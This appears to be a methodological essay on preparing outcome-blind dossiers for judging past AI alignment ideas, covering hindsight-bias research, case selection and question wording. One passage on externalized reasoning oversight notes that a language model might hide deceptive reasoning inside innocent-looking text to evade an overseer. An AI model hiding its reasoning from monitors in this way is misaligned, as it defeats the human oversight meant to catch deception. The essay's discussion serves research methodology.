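# Building outcome-blind historical dossiers from dated AI alignment writings

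## What is an outcome-blind dossier?

An outcome-blind dossier is a file on one research idea as it stood on a chosen past date. It holds what people had written about the idea by that date and leaves out everything that shows how the idea turned out. A researcher reads the writings, commits to a written judgment of the idea, and only then opens a sealed account of what happened. The exercise gives researchers practice in judging research before the results are in, and the written record lets someone later assess how good their judgments were.

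The ideas come from AI alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still largely do not know what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice much of the field works only on behaviour. For example, a researcher might propose a way to train a chatbot to admit ignorance, or a test for whether a system is deceiving its users.

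Nobody has time to try every such proposal, so much depends on research taste, the ability to choose problems and approaches that prove worthwhile. Some researchers also use the word for smaller choices within a project, such as which odd result to investigate, but a dossier mostly tests the choice of idea. Taste is hard to train because feedback on it is slow. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that truly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year.

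Olah's remedy is to get much more feedback, using methods that take less effort but give noisier results. Researchers can list their ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. When somebody else tries an idea they once had, they can compare the result with what they expected. Olah also recommends interviewing colleagues about how they pick problems, asking where one's own community has gone wrong in the last few years, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. His advice is a rough note from experience, and he thinks these exercises helped him and a few people he mentored.

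Each exercise has a weakness. A mentor's rating is an opinion, and the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy replied to Olah that most of his own research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. Other people's results are better evidence, but the reader can't control when they arrive. History books usually reveal the outcome. A dossier also takes its cases from history, but it withholds the outcome so that the reader's judgment can turn out to be wrong.

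### Parts and roles

The dossier consists of a packet, a verdict form and an outcome key. The packet is what the reader sees before judging, such as posts, papers and the comments under them. The verdict form is where the reader records probabilities and reasons. The outcome key is the sealed account of what happened, with its sources and the rule for deciding the question.

The vantage date is the past date at which the exercise places the reader, and the packet may contain nothing from after it. If the vantage date is 1 June 2019, the packet can include a post from 31 May but not a comment added to that post on 2 June, even though both now appear on the same page.

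The preparer, who may be a person or a program, assembles the packet and may know the outcome. The judge reads the packet and gives a verdict without knowing the outcome. The preparer has to watch for leaks, meaning anything in the packet that carries information from after the vantage date. A line at the top of a 2019 post that begins "Update, 2022" is easy to spot, but a vote count that kept growing for years is harder to notice. The preparer can deal with a leak by redaction, which means removing or masking text, or can look for a capture, which is a copy of the page that an archive stored at a recorded time.

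The judge produces a committed verdict, which is a dated judgment with probabilities and reasons that nobody can change after the reveal. Sealing and dating are meant to guard against two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it.

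### Three senses of "knowable at the date"

A judge who gets a case wrong will want to know whether the right answer was knowable. "Knowable" can mean at least three things: that the answer had already been stated in public, that a diligent search could have found it, or that someone could have inferred it by combining public information.

In an invented example, a researcher proposes to catch a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) in a lie by asking it the same question in twenty different wordings and looking for answers that disagree. The vantage date is again 1 June 2019, and the main objection had already been stated: in April 2019 somebody wrote on a public forum that a model could learn to tell the same lie whatever the wording. If the packet includes that objection and the judge passes over it without a reason, the judge is at fault.

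Suppose a 2017 master's thesis in a university's online repository reports that the method failed in a trial on a small question-answering program. The failure was findable, because a search for the obvious keywords brings up the thesis, even though no one on the forum ever cited it. Patent examiners have had to define findability in detail, because an inventor cannot patent what the public already has. Under the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rule in *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art*, a document is public if people interested and ordinarily skilled in the field could locate it with reasonable diligence, and the examiner need not show that anyone read it.

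In the court cases behind the rule, a doctoral thesis that a university library had indexed and shelved counted as public, but theses that could be found only through cards filed by student name, in a shoe box in a chemistry library, did not. A technical report on a website did not count either, because the site listed reports only by author or year and its keyword search was unreliable. A newsgroup posting did count. Confidential papers inside an organisation are not public however many copies circulate, and by that standard the public could not have known of an AI company's internal memo even if the whole staff had read it. The judge of a dossier normally does no searching, so the preparer has to search diligently, and a packet that leaves out a findable document such as the indexed thesis is faulty.

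Inference is a looser standard. Suppose a 2018 paper reports that larger models treat different wordings of a question almost identically, and a paper from another field reports that consistency checks catch only liars who handle each wording separately. Neither paper mentions the other, but someone who had read both could have inferred that consistency checks would get weaker as models grew.

Such pairs exist in real literatures. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) collects seven from medicine. In the earliest, from 1986, one set of papers reported that dietary fish oil can lower blood viscosity, and another reported abnormally high blood viscosity in patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit.

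Swanson and Smalheiser write that joining two links does not prove the conclusion and only draws attention to a connection that may be worth investigating. A dossier preparer who knows that an idea failed can probably find two old papers that together point to failure, and is unlikely to look for pairs that point to success. It is therefore sensible to record in the outcome key the sense in which each decisive fact was knowable, and to be lenient with a judge who missed an inference that nobody in the field had drawn.

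### Practices behind the exercise

Soldiers have long trained on something similar. In the late nineteenth century, Julius von Verdy du Vernois built decision games out of problems that commanders had faced in recent wars. *Decision-Forcing Cases* (Gudmundsson, 2021) describes the modern form, which puts players in the position of a real person with a real problem. The story stops when the person must decide. Players devise a solution and defend it under questioning from a facilitator, who then usually tells them what the person actually did and what happened as a result. Teachers call this last step "the reveal" or "the historical solution".

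In one case at the Marine Corps University, players take the role of Michelangelo in 1528, when he has just been put in charge of Florence's fortifications. Beforehand they read a proposal for improving the walls, which Machiavelli wrote shortly before he died, and two short articles on the armies and fortresses of Renaissance Italy. Machiavelli's proposal could go straight into a dossier's packet, but modern articles could not because their authors know how the period ended.

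Most of the work in making such a case is removing what the protagonist could not have known, because the usual source is an account by someone who knows the ending. In Wavell Room's *Creating Decision Forcing Cases*, Gudmundsson lists what to remove: the intentions of other parties, the results of decisions, and even unit symbols on a map. His motto is "when in doubt, leave it out". In a companion piece, Wavell Room's *How to Make a Decision-Forcing Case*, he starts from the memoirs of Field Marshal William Slim. He recommends drawing up a timeline, which makes "impossible knowledge" easier to spot, and then testing the case early to find gaps. Gudmundsson (2013), in *Retrospective Case Studies*, also warns teachers against any remark, gesture or facial expression that might betray their opinion during the discussion.

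Decision-forcing cases do not need a score, and some facilitators, who think the point is to awaken curiosity, never reveal the ending. But forecasters want to know how accurate they are. The 2022 tool Pastcasting lets them find out immediately by having them forecast questions that have already resolved. *Introducing Pastcasting* explains that the questions come from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two websites where people forecast public events. The user sees a question from a past vantage point and can look things up with a filtered search, which first limits results to pages from before that date. Because websites change their contents, the tool then passes the results through the Internet Archive, though this step is slow and some users skip it. After entering a forecast, the user sees the answer and a score relative to the crowd's forecast at the time.

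None of this helps if the user remembers the answer, so the tool has a button for skipping such questions. The button relies on users being honest, and it does not cover vaguer kinds of knowledge. One user of the tool described in *Introducing Pastcasting* reported relying on a present-day sense of the world and making strange errors, because the event had happened, but after the question's deadline.

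Developers of AI forecasting programs have since used the same method on a larger scale. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions. Each comes with a frozen collection of tens of thousands of web pages, and the server blocks any document from after the simulated present. A developer can change the program and have every answer graded within hours, rather than the months a live tournament would take. FutureSearch expects the approach to carry over to research and other work whose quality shows only long afterwards, which is what a dossier attempts on a small scale.

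In *Predicting the Past*, an article in the American Historical Review, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that historians already guess what missing documents would show, usually without saying that they are guessing. For example, one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to be an issue in 1940, but archival discoveries later showed that the debts went on causing diplomatic tension for decades. Such published guesses are hard to score because they are often vague and historians rarely say how confident they are.

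Gill and colleagues therefore propose tournaments in retrodiction, or prediction about the past. The organisers collect and read recently released archival documents that the participants have not seen. Participants receive some context and predict what the documents show, choosing among a few options or answering freely. The organisers record each prediction with its reasons, assumptions and confidence. A pilot project, whose description is also titled *Predicting the Past*, set out to test up to 300 retrodictions on human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt.

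A tournament, like a dossier, separates the preparer from the judge and requires reasons and stated confidence. The two differ in what information is withheld. A historian in a tournament may use everything that has come to light since the event except the documents in question, while the judge of a dossier sees the documents but not the later history.

### What changes with alignment writing

Alignment ideas seldom have results as clear as those of a battle or a resolved Metaculus question, partly because researchers do not agree on what would count as success. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), they often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one conception, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it, so a training method that makes a chatbot follow instructions better has worked. A researcher who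 worries about what underlying goals the system might have can look at the same results and say that the method did not solve the real problem. "Was this a good idea?" is therefore a poor question for a verdict form. A narrower question, such as "Had a second research group reproduced the main result by the end of 2021?", is better because two people with opposite views of alignment can agree on the answer.

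The field is also small. Roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and probably a few dozen did ten years earlier. Most experienced researchers already know how any idea that drew much attention turned out, so few could judge it if everyone who recognized a case skipped it. Newcomers are less likely to know the outcome, but they may also lack the background to follow the argument. Forecasting sites can draw on a wide public and a large stock of questions on many subjects. People preparing alignment cases have neither, so they may have to pick obscure ideas to find judges who don't already know the outcome.

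Dated alignment writings give the preparer unusually good raw material. Alignment researchers have carried on much of their argument publicly in writing, on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where dated objections often appear directly below a proposal. The preparer can therefore often use what people wrote at the time instead of reconstructing it from what they remembered later. Slim, by contrast, published his memoirs in 1959 about events between 1916 and 1941, so anyone who prepares a case from them has to remove decades of hindsight.

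The material can be hard to find, though. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) describes a field whose members share ideas across different media for the sake of speed, which makes it opaque to outsiders. Even a thorough search will leave a gap because, as *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* points out, public posts and papers offer little insight into the step-by-step process of research. A judge can read the published arguments about an idea, but will rarely see the abandoned attempts and private doubts that the researchers also had to go on.

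## Why hide the outcome instead of setting it aside?

Hiding the outcome is the laborious part of preparing a dossier. If judges could ignore how an idea turned out when told to, nobody would need to search for leaks, and experienced researchers could judge the cases they remember. The extra work is justified only if that instruction fails often enough to matter.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic test of the instruction is Fischhoff's 1975 psychology paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage, from a history book, described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The others described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha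 victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage plus a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%, although it never happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons and found an increase in every one, averaging 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not).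 The effect was largest for outcomes that had looked unlikely, which is a problem for a dossier because a researcher has most to learn from surprising cases.

The ending also changed what students thought was important in the passage. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of a statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students with no ending gave it 4.28, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. A judge who knows that an alignment idea failed may read a packet the same way, so that the one objection that proved right seems to stand out from a long comment thread.

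Nobody had yet asked the students to disregard the ending, and some of the increase could be reasonable. Fischhoff concedes that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars could properly raise an estimate of 50% after hearing that they had won another. In a second experiment, he therefore gave 80 students passages with endings and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. The instruction had reduced the bias by less than two points, which could be due to chance. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for the outcome it reported than those who had not.

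The bias varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, students who read that the British had won rated that outcome 29.8% likely, against 29.4% for uninformed students, so the bias was practically absent on the most famous example. The gap reached 18 points on one of the therapy cases. Fischhoff attributed the weak result for the war to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people.

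People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. An honest judge can make this mistake too, which is one reason to record the verdict before revealing the outcome.

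### A mixed record of replication

FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. It lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study, one as successful and two as failed.

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues successfully replicated the second experiment with 890 people. They found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

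Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect (d = 0.12). The reported 95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on 0.12, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. If the lower limit is missing a minus sign, for example, the data are compatible with no effect.

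The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), also found no significant difference, but it may not be independent of the study by Seda and colleagues. Both studies added a test of depressive symptoms, and their abstracts give the main result in almost the same words. If both come from one project, the atlas contains one failure rather than two.

One large success and one or two failures make the size of hindsight bias hard to predict, but they do not disprove it. Nobody has shown why the Brazilian result was so much weaker. The translation, the participants or chance could explain it.

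The most relevant evidence for a dossier concerns research results. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had people read descriptions of experiments. Those told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to replicate, than people who considered the same results as hypothetical. Chen and colleagues also repeated this study, with 608 people, and again found the bias (d = 0.40).

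Some people, then, apparently do disregard an outcome, at least on some material. But a preparer cannot tell in advance which judges will manage it on which cases, and this is enough reason to hide the outcome when possible.

### Judging a decision by its result

A person can show outcome bias without hindsight bias. A judge might correctly say that an idea had a one-in-five chance of working and still think the researcher foolish for trying it, because it failed.

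Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested this with 692 people online, repeating an experiment that Baron and Hershey ran on 20 students in 1988. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. About half the participants read that the operation succeeded, and the rest read that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The outcome's effect on ratings was d = 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did.

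These effects are large, and misjudged odds probably explain little of them, since the passage states the risk of death. But the replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without being told the result, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Knowing the outcome affects experts' judgment too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury. Mild, reversible harm became severe and permanent, and vice versa. The 112 anesthesiologists who reviewed the cases were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the harm was severe.

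On a verdict form, hindsight bias would mostly distort the probabilities, while outcome bias would distort the answer to a question such as "Should two people have spent six months on this?", which is closer to what people mean by research taste. Outcome bias can also affect anyone who grades the judge's reasons after seeing the outcome key, because an argument that led to the right answer will look better.

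### Can people ignore an outcome if they want to?

Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event, and then cannot return to their earlier state of mind. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's rival explanation, in *Intentionally Biased* (2019), is that people generally can ignore information but don't want to.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn first ran a study modelled on Fischhoff's work, in which participants learned the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and estimated how many other people would choose it. About 70% of participants thought that using the correct answer would make their estimates more accurate, so they were probably not trying to ignore it. In another study, the researchers asked people in advance whether they would use the answer if they had it, then randomly chose who would receive it. Only those who had said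 they would use it showed hindsight bias.

In one experiment, 571 mock jurors considered a man accused of killing his ex-wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from a phone call in which he confessed, and the judge told the jurors to disregard the call because the police had intercepted it without a warrant. Fewer jurors voted guilty when the judge also explained what would follow from allowing searches without warrants. According to Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know—Unless You Really Want To*, the more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to disregard the evidence.

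Some of the outcome-bias data fit this account. Most of the people Aiyer and colleagues tested thought they should take the result into account when rating the decision, and only 44 said they should not. Yet even those 44 rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are biased only when they mean to be. The group is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08). The study that asked people about their intentions beforehand also has a weakness. Dietvorst and Simonsohn assigned the answer at random but not the intention to use it, and people who plan to ignore an answer may simply be better at ignoring things.

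If the rival explanation is even partly right, the wording of an instruction matters a good deal. General warnings have worked poorly. *I knew it all along* cites a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told people about hindsight bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. His later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people has no discernible effect.

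An instruction to ignore the outcome may work better if it gives a reason. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 first-year psychology students to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that a man who had murdered his mother would offend again after his release. Students with no later information gave an average rating of 57, and those who read that he had gone on to commit a violent offence gave 78. A third group read about the new offence but were told to ignore it because nobody could have known about it at the time of the assessment, and they gave 64. Among 49 professionals who worked with offenders, the corresponding averages were 45, 50 and 45, with no significant bias.

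This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one case with fewer than 25 people in each group. The estimated bias remaining in the instructed students is about 6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 18. The professionals may also have had a bias that the study was too small to detect.

A preparer who must rely on an instruction should explain the reason for it rather than just write "Please avoid hindsight bias." The preparer should say that the verdict measures what a reader could have concluded on 1 June 2019, that nobody had the later result on that date, and that using it would make the judge's record useless to the judge. The last point matters because a judge who thinks the task is to be right about the idea has good reason to use the outcome.

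### When the judge already knows

In a field as small as alignment, some judges will recognise a case even if the preparer disguises it. The usual remedy is to have them argue for an outcome that did not happen. Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have come out the opposite way. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it.

Considering alternative outcomes can also backfire. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2002 experiment by Sanna and colleagues that reused the case of the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to write down two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to consider it more likely, while those who had to write down ten considered it less likely. The explanation is that two thoughts come to mind easily but ten are hard to find, and people take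 the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was implausible.

The choice of alternative matters for the same reason. In a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues, which Munnich and colleagues also describe, people predicted the winner of a basketball division. Imagining a different strong team as the winner reduced bias in their judgments more than imagining a weak team did. The benefit appeared in people who enjoy effortful thinking, and it carried over to their unrelated predictions about football and television comedies.

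Munnich and colleagues then ran two experiments on hindsight bias about research findings, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Some participants saw only the designs of four published studies, others also saw the results, and others saw the results with an explanation. The researchers found little bias in any group. All the participants had to explain how each study could have come out differently before they rated it, and Munnich and colleagues speculate that this step removed the bias. But no group skipped the step, so the experiments can't show whether it removed the bias or whether there was little bias to remove.

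If a judge already knows that the consistency check in the earlier invented example failed, the preparer should ask them for two reasons why it might have worked. Asking for an exhaustive list, even for the sake of rigour, could make the failure look more inevitable. The exercise will help least with cases whose alternatives now seem absurd, which are the cases where the judge needs it most. The judge should record on the verdict form that they knew the outcome, and the verdict should stay out of any comparison with blind ones.

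### What blinding adds

Blinding works whichever explanation of the bias is right, because a judge who never learned the outcome has nothing to ignore and no temptation to use it. An instruction to set the outcome aside works only if the judge accepts it and manages to follow it, and nobody else can check whether that happened. The same doubt applies to a language model told to forget everything after the vantage date. Other people can at least inspect a blinded packet for leaks.

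Hiding the outcome protects how a judge reads the dossier as well as the probability they give at the end. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students told to ignore the ending still rated the statements in the passage much as students without that instruction did. For 128 of 184 statements, both groups' ratings differed in the same direction from those of students who hadn't been told the ending. A judge could in principle correct a probability by subtracting ten points, but couldn't similarly correct for having paid attention to the wrong paragraphs.

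Hindsight bias is worse than ordinary noise because it moves a judge's probabilities towards what actually happened, which improves the judge's score. Someone who would have said 30% without knowing the outcome, but says 40% because they know the event occurred, scores better and may mistake the improvement for taste. Even a modest bias could therefore spoil a comparison between a veteran who remembered half the cases and a newcomer who remembered none.

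Hiding an outcome does not remove everything else the judge has learned since the vantage date. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. Their memories shifted towards the true values even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. Similarly, a judge who has never heard of the consistency check still knows roughly how language models have developed since 2019. Blinding is therefore most useful for questions that later progress in the field does not answer by itself.

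## Which idea, date and question make a fair case?

Even after a preparer removes every later fact from a packet, the choice of idea can hint at the outcome. Most people would start with ideas they remember, which are mostly those that succeeded or failed conspicuously. Suppose that of 40 ideas listed from some past year, 4 clearly succeeded, 4 clearly failed and 32 fizzled out or remain undecided. A judge who knows nothing else about an idea on that list should give it a 10% chance of success. If the preparer uses only the 8 memorable ideas, the judge should start at 50% instead, and can work that out without knowing anything about alignment.

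The judge can often score even better by asking why this idea was chosen as a case. If the packet contains a short post with two lukewarm comments, the most likely reason is that the idea later turned out to matter. If the packet is full of enthusiasm, the most likely reason is that the idea failed embarrassingly. Preparers will tend to choose surprising outcomes because they make good lessons, so judges can score well by predicting the opposite of what most people thought at the time. That habit would mislead them in real research, where most neglected ideas stay neglected.

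### Drawing from a dated list

The remedy is to choose at random from a list that somebody wrote before anyone knew the outcomes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a list published on or before the vantage date, and number its entries.
2. Write down the grounds for rejecting an entry, such as "fewer than two public documents from before the vantage date".
3. Put the entries in random order with a computer, and save the order.
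4. Work down the order, noting each rejected entry and the reason.
5. Make a dossier for every entry that remains until there are enough, including ideas that fizzled or are still undecided.

The second and fourth steps matter because a preparer who knows that an idea went nowhere will probably find it dull, and can easily skip it by claiming there isn't enough material. The grounds for skipping an idea should refer only to what existed at the vantage date. An idea that died early usually has less written about it, so a rule that counted all the writings, including later ones, would remove the failures again.

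Judges should know how the preparer chose the cases. If most of the ideas failed, a judge who always predicts failure will often be right, so the preparer may want to draw known successes at a higher rate. This is fair as long as the judges are told the proportions.

### What the lists leave out

Alignment has usable lists for most years since 2016. The earliest series is by a donor writing as Larks, who compared each organisation's annual output with its budget. Larks ended the series after six years, explaining in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) that the reviews took too much time, conflicts of interest had built up, and large funders had made small donors' choices matter less. The last review covers papers from December 2020 to November 2021 and ends with a dated bibliography, so a preparer can draw a single paper from it. The reviews mostly leave out outreach and unpublished work, and they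 only sample the most productive academic groups. Larks also largely followed the field's custom of not discussing weak papers, so cases drawn from these reviews will make the field look better than it was.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) uses a different unit from the previous list. Its table covers 24 organisations, academic labs and research programmes, from DeepMind to one person's summer project. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on it and added their own opinions, some with probabilities. They were unfamiliar with most academic alignment work and included only a few academics.

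For 2023, Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* lists every agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Many entries give a short summary, the reasoning behind the work, known critiques, and rough staff and funding figures. Gavin left out governance, secret work, and research by academics and ordinary labs who don't call it alignment. He warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. His rule also excludes agendas that people had given up before 2023, so a judge's record on cases from this list doesn't measure how well they assess ideas that were abandoned early.

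The lists can also leak later information, because their authors kept editing them. Thomas and Eli rewrote their entry on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented. In Gavin's list, the entry on causal foundations gives a staff estimate of "4-8", the figure a reader suggested in the comments. These corrections are harmless if they came within days, but an author could also add a sentence years later. The preparer should number the entries from an early capture of the page.

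### Setting the vantage date

The vantage date has to be late enough for the packet to include a clear statement of the idea and at least one serious objection. Otherwise the judge is only reacting to a summary. The date also has to come before the decisive result.

It is safer to use one vantage date for every case from the same list, such as the last day of the year in which the list appeared. A preparer who knows when the result came out may want to set the date just before it, when the argument was at its richest, but a judge who sees a vantage date of 14 March 2023 could guess that something happened on 15 March. If the decisive result for an idea was already public by the shared date, the preparer should reject that entry under the written grounds rather than change the date.

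The preparer should also fix the date before gathering any documents. Otherwise, a preparer who finds a strong objection from three weeks after the planned date can easily persuade themselves that a slightly later date would be more natural.

The entry on "externalized reasoning oversight" in Thomas and Eli's table makes a suitable case because a judge placed at 31 December 2022 could reasonably decide either way. In this approach, a language model has to write out its reasoning in English, and an overseer checks the text for deceptive thoughts. The model might hide its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and at the time nobody had an overseer they could trust to find it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had also pointed out that an AI could do enormous harm as a side effect, without having any deceptive thoughts for the overseer to catch. But Thomas thought the approach worth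 exploring further, and Eli found it promising, especially if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the language models of the day.

### Wording the question

A preparer who knows how events turned out can reveal it in the question without noticing. "Did Anthropic's work on externalised reasoning go quiet before chain-of-thought monitoring became popular?" is an extreme example. It assumes two later events and uses a label that may have meant little to a reader in 2022. A preparer can also reveal the outcome more subtly, by asking about the one weakness that turned out to be decisive and ignoring the five others that people worried about at the time.

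To avoid this, the preparer can take the question from something people said they were unsure about at the vantage date, and use their vocabulary. Thomas and Eli wrote that a key question for this agenda was how to keep the model reasoning in English when training might push it towards more efficient reasoning that humans can't follow. A reader in 2022 could well have asked, "By 31 December 2025, will at least three organisations have published experiments on whether an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a language model's written reasoning?"

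The question needs a resolution rule, which the preparer writes before looking for the answer. For this question, the rule could be that a paper or a public post with results counts but a proposal does not, that a paper with authors from two organisations counts for only one of them, and that each work is dated by its first public version. The rule should also name where to search and who decides borderline cases.

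The horizon, the date by which the answer must arrive, can change the answer. Gavin's 2023 list includes externalised reasoning oversight at Anthropic, with two outputs that year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists the same agenda among those without public outputs. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an entry on chain-of-thought monitoring, a closely related idea, has 17 outputs. A judge who predicted steady publication would look right after one year, wrong after two and right again after three. Part of the swing comes from a change of subject, because the 2024 entry is about one company's project and the 2025 entry covers anybody's work on the idea. Whoever writes the question has to specify whether it is about a team or an idea.

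Whether OpenAI's Superalignment work ended depends on whether the question is about the team or its research agenda. The team was formed to prepare for aligning an AI that could itself do alignment research at a human level, and Gavin estimated that it had about 30 people and $100 million worth of computing power. The 2024 list put "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'" in its "graveyard" for inactive agendas. A reader objected in the comments that, according to press reports, the whole team had dissolved and its leaders had left. A contributor to the list replied that related work was continuing elsewhere at OpenAI, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still active.

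Later lists are a convenient place to look for outcomes, but they can omit work or describe it incorrectly, so a preparer needs to open the underlying papers before writing the outcome key. The first version of the 2024 list left out Steve Byrnes's research on giving AI something like human social instincts. Byrnes commented that he was still working on it, and the authors added him. Under the 2025 list, a commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the titles given for the company's three outputs did not match any real papers or posts, although the links were correct.

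Some questions will have no answer by the horizon, so the verdict form needs an "unresolved" option with its own probability. This option applies when the question is whether a method works and nobody has tested it properly. It does not apply when the question is whether three organisations will have published experiments and a thorough search finds only two, because the answer is then no. Treating a missing test as a failure would penalise judges for believing in ideas that nobody tried. Unresolved cases should stay in the set, because dropping them would leave only ideas with clear outcomes, which is the bias that the random draw was meant to remove.

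A question with no deadline can stay unresolved indefinitely. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how agents can reason about a world too complex for them to model fully. Thomas gave a probability below 10% that it would connect with deep learning "in time", meaning before artificial general intelligence arrives. The estimate is a useful record of one researcher's opinion, but nobody can score it yet. A preparer could instead ask whether anyone would publish, by the end of 2025, an experiment applying the theory to a neural network.

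### True, taken up, or worth funding

"Was it a good idea?" combines at least three questions: whether the idea was true, whether other people took it up, and whether it was worth funding at the time. The answers can differ for the same idea.

Advice on infant sleeping position is a clear example from medicine. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. One reviewer copied out the advice on sleeping position without the publication date, and another classified it, so the year could not influence the classification. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share of the texts favoured putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* switched from recommending the back in its 1955 edition to the front in 1956. Spock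 later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit.

The idea that babies are safer sleeping on their fronts was false. Front sleeping greatly raises the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Yet parents in several countries adopted it on a huge scale. A study comparing sleeping positions would also have been well worth funding in 1956, when the advice was spreading untested. A judge with an excellent sense of what becomes popular could have correctly predicted that parents would adopt front sleeping and still been wrong about its safety.

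A question about uptake should name a group of people and a measure, because uptake also depends on place. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, by Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022), notes that adherence to back sleeping still varies around the world, although many guidelines recommend it.

For alignment ideas, uptake is usually the easiest of the three to settle, because publications can be counted. Whether an idea is true is harder to settle and often requires a later experiment. No later event settles whether an idea was worth funding. Gavin lists a project by the Alignment of Complex Systems group on how language models interact with one another, with four people and about $300,000. A year later, it was in the graveyard of the 2024 list. This shows that the project stopped, but a small project can stop because it has answered its question or because its members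 found something better to do.

The funding question works better as a choice between projects. The preparer can draw three entries from the same list, give the judge the costs known at the time, and ask which one deserved the next $300,000 and why. The outcome key can report what happened to each project, but people who have not seen it should assess the judge's reasons, to avoid outcome bias.

### Evidence that nobody had combined

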